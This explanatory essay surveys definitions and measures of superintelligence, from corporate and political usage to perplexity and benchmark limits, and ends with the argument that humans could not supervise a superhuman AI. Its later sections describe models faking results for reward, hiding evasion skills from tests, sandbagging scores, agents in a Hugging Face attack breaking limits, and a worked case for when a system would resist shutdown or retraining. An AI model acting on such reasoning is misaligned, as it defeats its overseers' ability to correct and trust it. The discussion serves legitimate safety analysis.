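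Meta uses the phrase "personal superintelligence", which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set out in an open letter in July 2025. He wanted everyone to have an AI that helps them pursue their own goals, make things and be a better friend, and he contrasted this with companies that would direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work. The letter does not specify whom the AI must surpass, by how much or at what. "Personal" describes who gets the system and what it is for, so the phrase expresses a product aim and a view about who should hold power. The aim commits Meta to wide distribution, though Zuckerberg said the company would be careful about which models it made free to download. An assistant might fulfil this aim even if specialists in every field outperformed it, whereas a system that surpassed all of humanity would not fulfil it if Meta kept the system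 to itself.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, introduced the term "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025. He meant very advanced AI that always works in the service of people, stays within limits and tends to specialise in particular problems. His examples included a medical superintelligence that diagnoses illness at least as well as experts. A system limited to medicine is superintelligent only in Bostrom's single-field sense, as a chess engine is.

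Suleyman's phrase is mainly a value statement, though it would require Microsoft to give up systems with unlimited scope and high autonomy. Its weakness is the word "always". If a humanist superintelligence serves people by definition, then a system that escaped control would never have counted as one, so the phrase is no assurance about any particular machine. Bostrom's 1998 definition had a similar problem because it included wisdom. The name of Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, also includes the hoped-for result.

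### "Super intelligence" becomes the official word for AI

In September 2026 the word acquired a much broader meaning when President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he would call AI "superintelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. He then asked his followers on social media to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", with no option to keep the old name. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence".

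The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that Trump signed an executive order on 29 September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. Agencies must use the new term in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. Older regulations and contracts can stay as they are. The leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, also signed a White House accord on super intelligence.

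Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order borrows the existing definition of AI in federal law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people. The definition does not require exceptional ability, so it includes spam filters and software that suggests films. Trump's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose wording for Congress, including on whether the new term should replace the old one in statutes.

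Other official names soon followed. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports on a new body led by the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members. The White House's *Lead the World in SI* credits the first lady with launching a Presidential Super Intelligence Challenge for schoolchildren. The challenge does not ask children to build a machine that surpasses all of humanity, so its name uses the term more loosely.

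Before the renaming in September, people could place present AI, AGI and superintelligence in order and argue about how to treat each. The government now uses the last term for all three, which removes that distinction. A space between "super" and "intelligence" sometimes marks the difference in print, but journalists have dropped it when quoting Trump, and nobody can hear it in a speech. When Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", he could have meant leading in today's AI industry or being first to build something far beyond it. Only the second involves a machine that people might be unable to control.

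In the week of Trump's speech, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence in the older sense of the word. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives their definition as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity. Under the second criterion, the ban could cover a dangerous system that isn't especially intelligent. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive people or to modify their own functions. Read literally, the deception criterion might already cover existing models.

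The bill has its own definition, so the new official vocabulary would not extend it to software such as spam filters. But the vocabulary could still confuse voters, who might hear that one politician wants to lead the world in super intelligence while another wants to outlaw it, and not realise that the two mean different things.

### Is the word marketing?

The renaming is the best evidence for the charge that the word is a sales pitch. Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, describes it as part of an effort to counter a public backlash against AI and the data centres that run it. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has started calling data centres "super intelligence factories". When he said "AI" at a White House event, he corrected himself and promised to get better at it. Company representatives told Lawler they were generally supportive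 of the change. Some planned to use "SI" when dealing with the federal government, while others did not expect the term to spread much further. In a YouGov poll that week, 53% of respondents thought "artificial intelligence" was the better term and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

Critics had already made a broader version of this charge. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that even "AI" is a marketing term that does not pick out a coherent set of technologies. The same objection can be made to "superintelligence", which sounds grander. A company can use the word to impress investors and recruits, and Meta published its letter during an expensive drive to hire researchers. The word can also direct regulators' attention to the future, because if the serious dangers belong to superintelligence, current products that fall short of it look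 ordinary by comparison. OpenAI's requests for light rules on existing systems fit this reading, but they fit a sincere concern about far more powerful systems equally well.

Defenders can reply that the word refers to a real goal. Good described the machine in 1965, before there was any such machine to sell, and recent progress makes it hard to dismiss the word as a slogan. Amodei points out that AI models could barely program four years earlier and now write most of the leading AI companies' software. The developers also say things that would be strange in an advertisement. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders said that their own goal might pose an existential risk, and that they were pursuing it partly because stopping everyone else would be so hard.

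That last point is weaker than it looks, because a warning that a product may be too powerful also tells customers that it is powerful. The charge and the reply can also both be true, since a word can describe something real and help sell it. "Organic" describes a real way of growing carrots and also helps sell them, but it is more than a sales word because an inspector can refuse to certify a farm.

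A company's wording is more than marketing if the company could fail to meet it, or if meeting it would require a significant sacrifice. Amodei's "powerful AI" meets the first condition, since he gave it features that people can check and a rough date. The old Microsoft contract met the second, because Microsoft would have lost its rights to later technology if AGI had been declared. Obeying OpenAI's rule against deploying superintelligence without control would also require a sacrifice, but without a definition it is hard to know when the rule begins to apply. "Personal superintelligence" fails the first condition, because Zuckerberg set no level of ability that a future Meta assistant could fall short of. The government's label meets neither condition, since it was applied to every AI system at once.

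### One system, eight answers

A hypothetical AI system works only through computers. It outperforms the best human experts in three-quarters of all cognitive fields, including mathematics, software and most of biology, but does poorly in the rest, such as long negotiations. Its developer can run a million copies at twenty times human speed. The best experts can match it in half of all fields if they use last year's AI. The developer rents the system to large companies and governments but not to individuals. It follows instructions in every test, but nobody can tell whether it would still do so if it detected that no one was watching.

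| Wording | Superintelligent? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's economic wording for AGI, carried over | Unclear | It could pass by wages and fail by hours |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Yes | It exceeds experts in most domains and has the output of a very large company |
| OpenAI's policy proposals, April 2026 | No | Experts with AI tools match it in half of all fields |
| Amodei's "powerful AI" | Yes | It beats top experts in most fields, with many fast copies |
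| Meta's "personal superintelligence" | No | Individuals cannot get it |
| Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence" | No | Nobody can show that it will stay within limits |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Probably | It exceeds people across many domains, though not all |
| Trump's order | Yes | All AI counts |

Several of these answers could change even if the system stayed the same. If the developer started selling subscriptions to the public, the system would come much closer to Zuckerberg's description. If a rival released a better assistant, the system would fall further short of OpenAI's April wording, because the experts it has to beat would have improved.

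The difference between OpenAI's own definitions of superintelligence matters most for safety. The company's 2025 rule is that nobody should deploy a superintelligent system without being able to align and control it, and nobody can show that they are able to do so with this system. The rule forbids releasing the system under the 2023 definition. The system is no easier to control under the April 2026 definition, but the rule no longer applies because the system doesn't count as superintelligent.

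## Levels, scores and measures

A measure that rival companies could all compute would help settle whether a system counts as superintelligent, and researchers have proposed several. Those that compare machines with people tend to stop being useful at about the point where superintelligence would begin. Others don't depend on human performance and still work beyond that point, but their scores are harder to interpret.

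### Percentiles of skilled adults

*Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, sorts systems by performance and by generality. Performance depends on how many skilled adults the system beats. Skilled adults are those who have the ability being tested, so a system's written English is compared only with that of fluent English speakers. Generality has two values, narrow and general.

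| Level | Performance | Narrow examples, 2023 | General examples, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2, competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| 3, expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers, image generators | None |
| 4, virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
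| 5, superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | None |

Superintelligence is in the last cell, which is for general systems at level 5. A system is at a given level if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better on some. Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks, so two evaluators using different lists could put the same system at different levels.

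Percentiles work well in the middle of this scale and badly at the top. Moving from competent to expert means overtaking another 40 of every 100 skilled adults, while moving from virtuoso to superhuman means overtaking the last one in a hundred. The scale does not measure improvement beyond that. A system that narrowly beats the best mathematician alive is at the same level in mathematics as one that beats her as easily as she would beat a schoolchild. Because the top level requires no particular margin over the best person, it is a much lower bar than Bostrom's or that of Genewein and colleagues. Morris and colleagues expect a superintelligence to also have skills that no person has, perhaps decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals. It would be at level 5 in those skills even if it performed them badly, because no person can perform them at all.

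### Ten domains and a ceiling

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplies the list of tasks that *Levels of AGI* lacks. It draws the list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by studying which test results tend to rise and fall together across people. The theory yields ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of an overall score. A system that scores 100% matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which is the paper's definition of AGI. The paper's results for two older models are out of date, but the pattern in them is still useful.

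| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4, 2023 | GPT-5, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

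The total is a plain sum, so a system could reach 90% without being able to retain anything new from one day to the next. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* avoids this by combining its own ten axes, which include planning and the use of tools, in a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together rather than adding them. With equal weights, a system with full marks on nine axes and a tenth of full marks on the other gets about 79%, compared with 91% from a plain average. A zero on any axis makes the whole score zero, so GPT-5's profile would score zero by this method. Multiplying is probably the better guide to whether a machine could take over a person's job, since an employee who forgot everything overnight would soon lose the job. It is a poor guide to danger, because a system without good hearing could still break into a network.

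Neither index can detect superintelligence, however the scores are combined. GPT-5 already had the full 10% for mathematics in 2025, and a system that solved problems no mathematician could solve would score no higher. Hendrycks and colleagues capped the scores deliberately, because they wanted to describe an educated individual and not a "superhuman aggregate" of everyone's knowledge. Removing the cap would not help much, since the tests contain no questions that separate a good student from a machine that surpasses every living expert. The axes of the Kardashev-style scale also stop at 1, which its designer sets at a reference point such as the performance of an expert team, so the scale needs a separate statistical test for superintelligence.

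### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter's informal definition, about achieving goals in a wide range of environments, has a mathematical version that does not mention people. They set it out in *Universal Intelligence*:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

The agent is π (pi), and Υ (upsilon) is its universal intelligence. An environment μ (mu) receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, much as a video game does. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce and that give a total reward between 0 and 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates μ on a chosen computer, the reference machine. Σ adds up the results for all the environments. Each extra bit of program halves an environment's weight, so simple environments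 count most.

A toy version has three environments, with programs far shorter than any real ones.

| Environment | K, in bits | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating pattern | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Maze | 3 | 1/8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Market with rival traders | 5 | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Agent A scores 0.225 + 0.05 + 0.006, or about 0.281. Agent B scores 0.125 + 0.1 + 0.028, or about 0.253. By this measure, A is more intelligent, although B does twice as well in the maze and more than four times as well in the market.

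Hutter also described the agent with the highest possible score, which he named AIXI. At each step, AIXI considers every program that could have produced what it has observed so far and weights each one by its length, as in the formula. It then calculates the average reward that each possible course of action would bring across those programs, and takes the best. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, regard this ideal as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence, with human-level AI somewhere along the way. The universal measure, unlike the ten-domain score, therefore allows scores well above human level.

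Nobody can compute it, though. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that produces the right output, a person would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will stop. AIXI needs the same impossible calculation at every step. Legg and Joel Veness tried an approximation in 2011 by generating random programs in a tiny language, running agents in the resulting environments and averaging the rewards. This could rank simple learning algorithms, but randomly generated programs rarely resemble the places where people would want to know how a superintelligence would perform, such as an office or a parliament.

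The choice of reference machine causes a more basic problem. Suppose another computer has a built-in instruction for markets, so that the market needs only 2 bits and the repeating pattern needs 5. Agent A now scores about 0.128 and agent B about 0.341, which reverses the ranking although neither agent has changed. Switching machines provably changes program lengths by no more than a fixed amount, but that amount might be 100 bits, and a 100-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of about 10^30. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), by Jan Leike and Hutter, shows that on a badly chosen machine, AIXI can predict that any departure from a fixed routine leads to permanent misery, so it never tries anything else and never corrects the prediction. The paper concludes that the measure is entirely subjective, a serious admission given that Hutter helped invent it. Two companies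 therefore could not use the formula to settle a dispute unless they had already agreed on a machine.

### Perplexity

AIXI predicts what will happen and chooses what to do about it. Developers can measure how well a language model does a version of the predicting, because during pretraining it does little except predict text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most modern AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor on an enormous amount of data. On 22 November 2026, he proposed that rival developers adopt perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a shared metric. OpenAI's leaders endorsed perplexity eight days later as part of their proposal for limits on superintelligence, and Constantin quotes them calling it the company's "closest approximation of model IQ".

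A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The score depends only on the probability it gave to the one that actually came:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

Here n is the number of tokens, p₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, and so on, and ln is the natural logarithm. Researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity" or "cross-entropy". *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the method with the sentence "I really like chocolate", which has four tokens if each word counts as one. Suppose a model gives those words probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4. The negative logarithms are 1.386, 2.079, 0.693 and 1.386, which average 1.386, and e^1.386 is 4. A perplexity of 4 means the model was as uncertain, on average,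 as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. If it had given "chocolate" a probability of 1/2 instead, its perplexity would be about 3.36. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

Prediction is equivalent to compression. A well-designed code uses few bits for tokens to which a model gives high probability and many for those to which it gives low probability, so the four words take 2, 3, 1 and 2 bits, or 8 in total. With the better model, they would take only 7. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) explains this link using Claude Shannon's source coding theorem, and tests whether better compressors also do better on benchmarks. Across about thirty public models, average benchmark scores rose almost in a straight line as compression improved. Some relationship of this kind makes intuitive sense, because a good way to predict the number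 at the end of a worked calculation is to do the calculation.

Perplexity is only loosely comparable to IQ, because it is not scaled against a human population and no point on its scale marks human-level ability. Language models much weaker than today's were already better than people at predicting the next token of ordinary text. A perplexity score can therefore show whether a system is below human ability or far above it only by comparison with models whose abilities are already known.

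### What OpenAI published

OpenAI released scores for 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, and a figure for an internal model. It tested them on a fixed sample of code from its own codebase, which it had held out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results, leaving out the internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Perplexity improved by 2% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second.

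The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. People who used both models would not have thought them similar in ability. On this reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and from teaching models to reason at length before answering. The scores don't reflect this progress because they are measured on the base model, before any of that training.

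The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, sped up in 2024, while OpenAI's perplexity barely moved until 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, when the index's growth nearly doubled, roughly when reasoning models arrived. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report, describes METR's tentative explanation for the later mismatch, in which perplexity broke from its trend but two capability indices did not. METR suggests that models may differ in how much they benefit from writing more tokens before they answer, which would affect their benchmark results but not their perplexity. METR published the idea on 5 December as a hypothesis, with less review than its usual research.

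Some of the curve's shape may also come from how OpenAI measured it, as the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested. OpenAI concedes that the held-out sample is small. It also changed its tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether it corrected for this. That change came too early to have produced the break in 2026. But a tokeniser that cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens makes each one harder to predict, so it could have hidden some real progress in 2024 and made the ratio of seven too large. thezvi doubts that the whole pattern is an artefact, and the further gap between GPT-6.2 and the internal model makes a real acceleration more likely.

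### Does better prediction mean more danger?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve in return. His main objection was that loss ignores reinforcement learning. To show how much this matters, he compared OpenAI's losses with an index of overall ability that Anthropic computes. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists the approximate figures.

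| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Anthropic's capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 are indistinguishable by loss, but their ability scores differ by more than 15 points. Of GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3, GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss, yet o3 scores 12 points higher on ability. A rule that halted development at a loss of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. The pattern is similar but smaller for Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

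Perplexity is also an average, and a dangerous skill may depend on a very small part of the text. If one token in every thousand is the decisive step in breaking into a computer, and a new model raises its probability for those tokens from 1% to 90%, that change lowers its average loss by ln 90 divided by 1,000, or about 0.0045. At the rate since February 2026, OpenAI's models improve by that much in under two weeks. Slightly better guesses about punctuation in code could lower the loss by the same amount. Yudkowsky objected, in a post that thezvi reproduces, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. If he is right, a company can use perplexity to tell that its next model will probably be stronger, but not which abilities will improve.

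Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model will tend to do. A base model has the same score whether its developers later train it to be an honest assistant or a deceptive one. The score is better seen as an early warning about general ability, available before post-training starts. For that purpose it has an advantage over computing power, the quantity in Amodei's proposed threshold for testing. A METR employee, speaking personally, wrote on social media that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using chips more efficiently. Perplexity would reflect those gains, which a rule based only on computing power would miss.

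### Comparing companies, and cheating

Raw perplexity does not work as a shared measure across companies, because it depends on how each model's tokeniser divides the text. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage of 100 characters, and the negative logarithm of that probability is 40. If one company's tokeniser cuts the passage into 25 tokens and the other's cuts it into 20, the losses per token are 1.6 and 2.0, so the second model looks much worse even though it predicted the passage equally well. Dividing by characters instead gives both models a loss of 0.4 per character. The companies would still need a suitable text to measure on. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, which follows in-house conventions that the company's own models may have learned well. For this reason, oaoage reports that only the slopes of the two companies' curves can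 be compared, not the loss values themselves.

An outside body could run every company's model on the same test text. It would have to keep the text secret, because a model trained on it would predict it very well, but then no one else could check that the text was a sensible choice.

If perplexity decided which models a company could go on developing, the company would probably cheat by making its models look worse, whereas the usual worry is that companies will inflate their scores. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's reply, describes his view that changes to the training set-up could worsen the score at almost no cost, without making the model weaker. For example, if a model gives the right token a probability of 90%, the loss on that token is 0.105. If a developer flattens the model's probabilities so that the same token gets 60%, the loss rises to 0.511, even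 though that token is still the most probable.

An honest company might also make the measure less useful by putting its effort into reinforcement learning, where the cap on pretraining does not apply. Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning carries a greater risk of misalignment. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for it, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of its recent incidents. These drawbacks are good reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, but weaker reasons to keep it secret. Before Kaplan replied, thezvi complained that Anthropic had said it preferred tests of ability without naming a specific one.

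### Above human level

Ordinary tests fail in a different way, by becoming too easy. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems get nearly everything right, so it can no longer separate a strong system from a much stronger one. Sarma and colleagues found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Many are also contaminated, meaning that their questions have leaked into the training data and a good score may reflect memory. Indices such as Epoch AI's get round saturation by linking tests of different difficulty. If models A and B take an easy test, and models B and C take a hard one, B's two results make it possible to compare A with C, though they never took the same test. The index can keep extending to stronger models for as long as someone can write a harder test.

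Writing a test requires someone who knows the answers. Suppose the answer key comes from the best experts, who are right about 90 of 100 difficult questions. A machine that answers all 100 correctly gets 90 marks, while one that reproduces the experts' views, mistakes included, gets 100. When a machine is more capable than the people who set the test, agreeing with them starts to earn more marks than being right. Human graders who judge the machine's reasoning may similarly reward an argument for being persuasive.

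Uneven ability also means that a system does not pass human level at a single moment. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing memories, so people were already struggling to write hard enough mathematics questions for a model that failed simple tests of recall. A total score hides this unevenness. A system with 5.7% in every domain would have the same total as GPT-5 but would be useless to a mathematician. Reporting a score for each domain is more honest than reporting a total, but a rule with one threshold needs a single number, and whoever decides how to combine the domains also decides which systems the rule covers.

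Games avoid some of these problems because the opponent supplies the difficulty. Chess engines have ratings far above any person's, and an engine rated 200 Elo points above its rival should score about 76% of the available points against it. No human needs to understand the moves to compare engines this way. But a chess rating measures only skill at chess, and nobody has found a similar contest for medicine or government.

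The best exception is mathematics, where checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 and 97 do. Proof checkers such as Lean extend this to whole theorems. Once a proof is written in a formal language, a small program confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The check is mechanical, so it works even if no person could have found the proof or could follow it. Genewein and colleagues list several results of this kind from 2026, including a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers' speed advantage, and a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from OpenAI, many of them with proofs in Lean.

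Open problems also make a test that nobody can contaminate in advance, because there are no answers to leak. They don't form a scale, however, because a proof either passes or fails, and the only guide to a problem's difficulty is how long people had failed to solve it. Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. A theorem about all even numbers that are also odd is easy to prove because there are no such numbers. A mistake in a long definition can also leave a theorem that applies to nothing, and it is much harder to spot.

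Nothing like Lean exists for testing persuasion, long-range planning or concealment, the abilities that matter most for loss of control. Kaplan wants companies to track some of these more directly, alongside a model's loss. According to 凤凰网, the measures he lists are a finished model's overall ability, its skill at evading monitoring and how far it speeds up AI research. These relate more directly to the danger than perplexity does, but skill at evasion is hard to test. Models often recognise tests, so a low score might mean either that a model cannot evade monitoring or that it concealed its ability to do so.

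## The argument that people could not supervise it

Testing a machine gets harder once it knows more than the people who wrote the test. The developers' main argument for dedicated safety work applies the same difficulty to training. It has six steps:

1. AI will become far more capable than the people who supervise it.
2. Developers train models by rewarding outputs that people judge to be good.
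3. People cannot reliably judge work they do not understand.
4. A system that learns from faulty judgements may acquire goals that nobody intended.
5. A very capable system with such goals could resist correction.
6. Developers therefore need reliable methods of alignment and oversight before they build the system.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a new research team, contains the core of the argument: "humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". The conclusion that safety must come first follows only if a failure would be hard to undo. If people could recall a badly trained superintelligence as easily as a carmaker recalls a car with faulty brakes, they could build it first and fix it afterwards. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that a superintelligence could resist correction.

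### Judging work that nobody understands

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that nothing will stop AI at the human level. Its example is Go, where programs went in a single year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest, so people had little time with a program that was roughly their equal. The paper's co-authors include Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence since before most of the developers existed.

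The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, with people in charge throughout. Human ability has always depended on tools, they argue, so AI should be compared with people who use AI. They also think some tasks leave little room to improve on trained humans, and predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than skilled teams at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

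AI has since overtaken the best specialists in parts of mathematics, which makes it hard to defend the idea that AI ability in general will stop near the human level. But proofs are among the easiest work to supervise, because a small program can check them, so supervising AI in mathematics doesn't show that people could supervise its work on something like an election. If people with AI tools do keep up with the strongest systems, they will depend on those tools, and somebody will have to check the tools too.

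Human raters also do less of the judging than they used to. According to *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an AI evaluator now usually does this part of alignment training by comparing a model's actions with a written description of how it should behave. This saves a great deal of labour, but it still relies on human judgement, because people write the description and decide whether the evaluator is applying it properly.

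Checking is often easier than doing, which is an obvious reply to the claim that people can't judge what they don't understand. A diner can tell that a soup is too salty without being able to cook. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives a harder case, in which a model writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. The user can see whether the program runs, but it is much harder to tell whether it is safe to run, whether it does what the user wanted, and whether the model is answering questions about it honestly.

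Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* compares the human supervisor to an eight-year-old choosing between adult job candidates, some of whom are manipulative. The child can tell who is friendly but not who will keep honest accounts. Unlike the child, developers can test the same candidate ten thousand times, erase its memory between tests and, with better interpretability, perhaps read its thoughts. These advantages help less if the AI can tell when it is being tested, as current models often can.

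### From faulty judgement to unintended goals

Suppose a model that cannot finish a task scores 0 for admitting it, 1 for faking a result that fools the rater, and −1 for a fake that the rater notices. If the rater notices 30% of fakes, faking scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, so reinforcement learning strengthens faking. Admitting failure scores better only if the rater notices more than half of all fakes. Raising the penalty to 9 lowers that threshold to 10%, but an honest model wrongly accused of faking would then lose 9 points too. The rater also notices a smaller share of fakes as the work gets harder to understand.

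This explains cheating, but a tendency to cheat is not yet a goal that the system carries into other situations. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes how such a goal might develop. A system that learns to deceive for reward could also form internal goals that conflict with human interests and persist beyond the situations it met in training. It could then seek power to pursue them. The paper presents this as what could happen without substantial effort to prevent it, not as an inevitable result of training.

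Optimists reply that alignment has largely worked so far. OpenAI's Jason Kwon told a forum in Seoul that models become more controllable in many ways as they become more capable (Bernama, 2024). For example, stronger models are better than the chatbots of 2022 at working out what a vague request is for, and they follow long lists of instructions with less prompting. Pachocki reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

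Pachocki still doesn't think this settles the matter. He distinguishes goal alignment (whether a system tries to accomplish its goal) from value alignment (whether it holds to principles when its instructions are unclear or its surroundings are unfamiliar or hostile). Kwon's observation is mostly about goal alignment. A value-aligned system would act with honesty and "love for humanity" whether or not it believed people were watching.

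Developers have two main ways to instil such values, and Pachocki finds a weakness in each. They can reward good behaviour during reinforcement learning, which works well on average but depends on how many kinds of situation the training covers. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against tricking people but broke other limits that followed from the same values. Developers can also draw on what a model learned in pretraining, by giving it material that shows well-behaved AI or by steering it towards the better parts of what it has read. But heavy training on very hard tasks may teach the model to twist its well-meaning thoughts to justify whatever reaches the goal.

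Success on ordinary requests is evidence of progress, but it reveals little about the rare situations that developers did not anticipate, which matter most for loss of control.

### Why such a system might resist correction

A system with unintended goals would be only a minor problem if people could retrain it. Bostrom proposes two theses about why retraining might fail. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. For example, a highly intelligent machine could have making paperclips as its only final goal. Some philosophers object that a fully rational mind would recognise moral truths and act on them. But Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction and planning, and a system with that skill would not necessarily be motivated to act morally.

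The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. It implies that a machine could be clever enough to take over and still want to, but it does not make a bad goal likely. Developers don't pick goals at random, and models learn from an enormous amount of human writing about right and wrong. Any argument that bad goals are likely has to rest on the evidence about training.

The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. A machine with the goal of calculating pi and one with the goal of ending traffic jams would both fail if somebody switched them off, and both could use more chips. Each would therefore have a reason to avoid shutdown and acquire chips, even without malice or a survival instinct. Each would also have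 a reason to avoid retraining, since a system retrained to pursue a different goal would stop working towards its present one.

Whether a system has reason to resist retraining depends on its chance of success. A system might value the future at 100 if it keeps its present goal and gets its way, 40 if it accepts retraining, and 0 if it resists and fails. It does better by resisting only if its chance of success is above 40%. With the same goals, it would submit at 5% and resist at 60%. A weaker model's obedience is therefore poor evidence that a stronger one would obey. The example assumes a system that plans ahead and cares about outcomes beyond its current task. A model whose only goal is to finish the next paragraph has much less reason to resist.

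Narayanan and Kapoor dispute this step by distinguishing intelligence from power. They argue that what a system can do depends on the access people give it, and that people can limit that access whatever the system's goals. Engineers already know how to restrict permissions, monitor activity and build in fail-safes. Businesses also have good reason not to trust a system with important decisions until it has done well with minor ones.

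This is a useful correction to arguments that infer domination directly from intelligence. It is weakest on computer security, because a system that is very good at breaking into other systems can take access that nobody gave it. Pachocki expects agents to be able to reach all but the most secure infrastructure.

### What OpenAI's agents did

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is relevant to both sides of this dispute. Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days in total at OpenAI studying it, and had access to more than a thousand transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They published the results in METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

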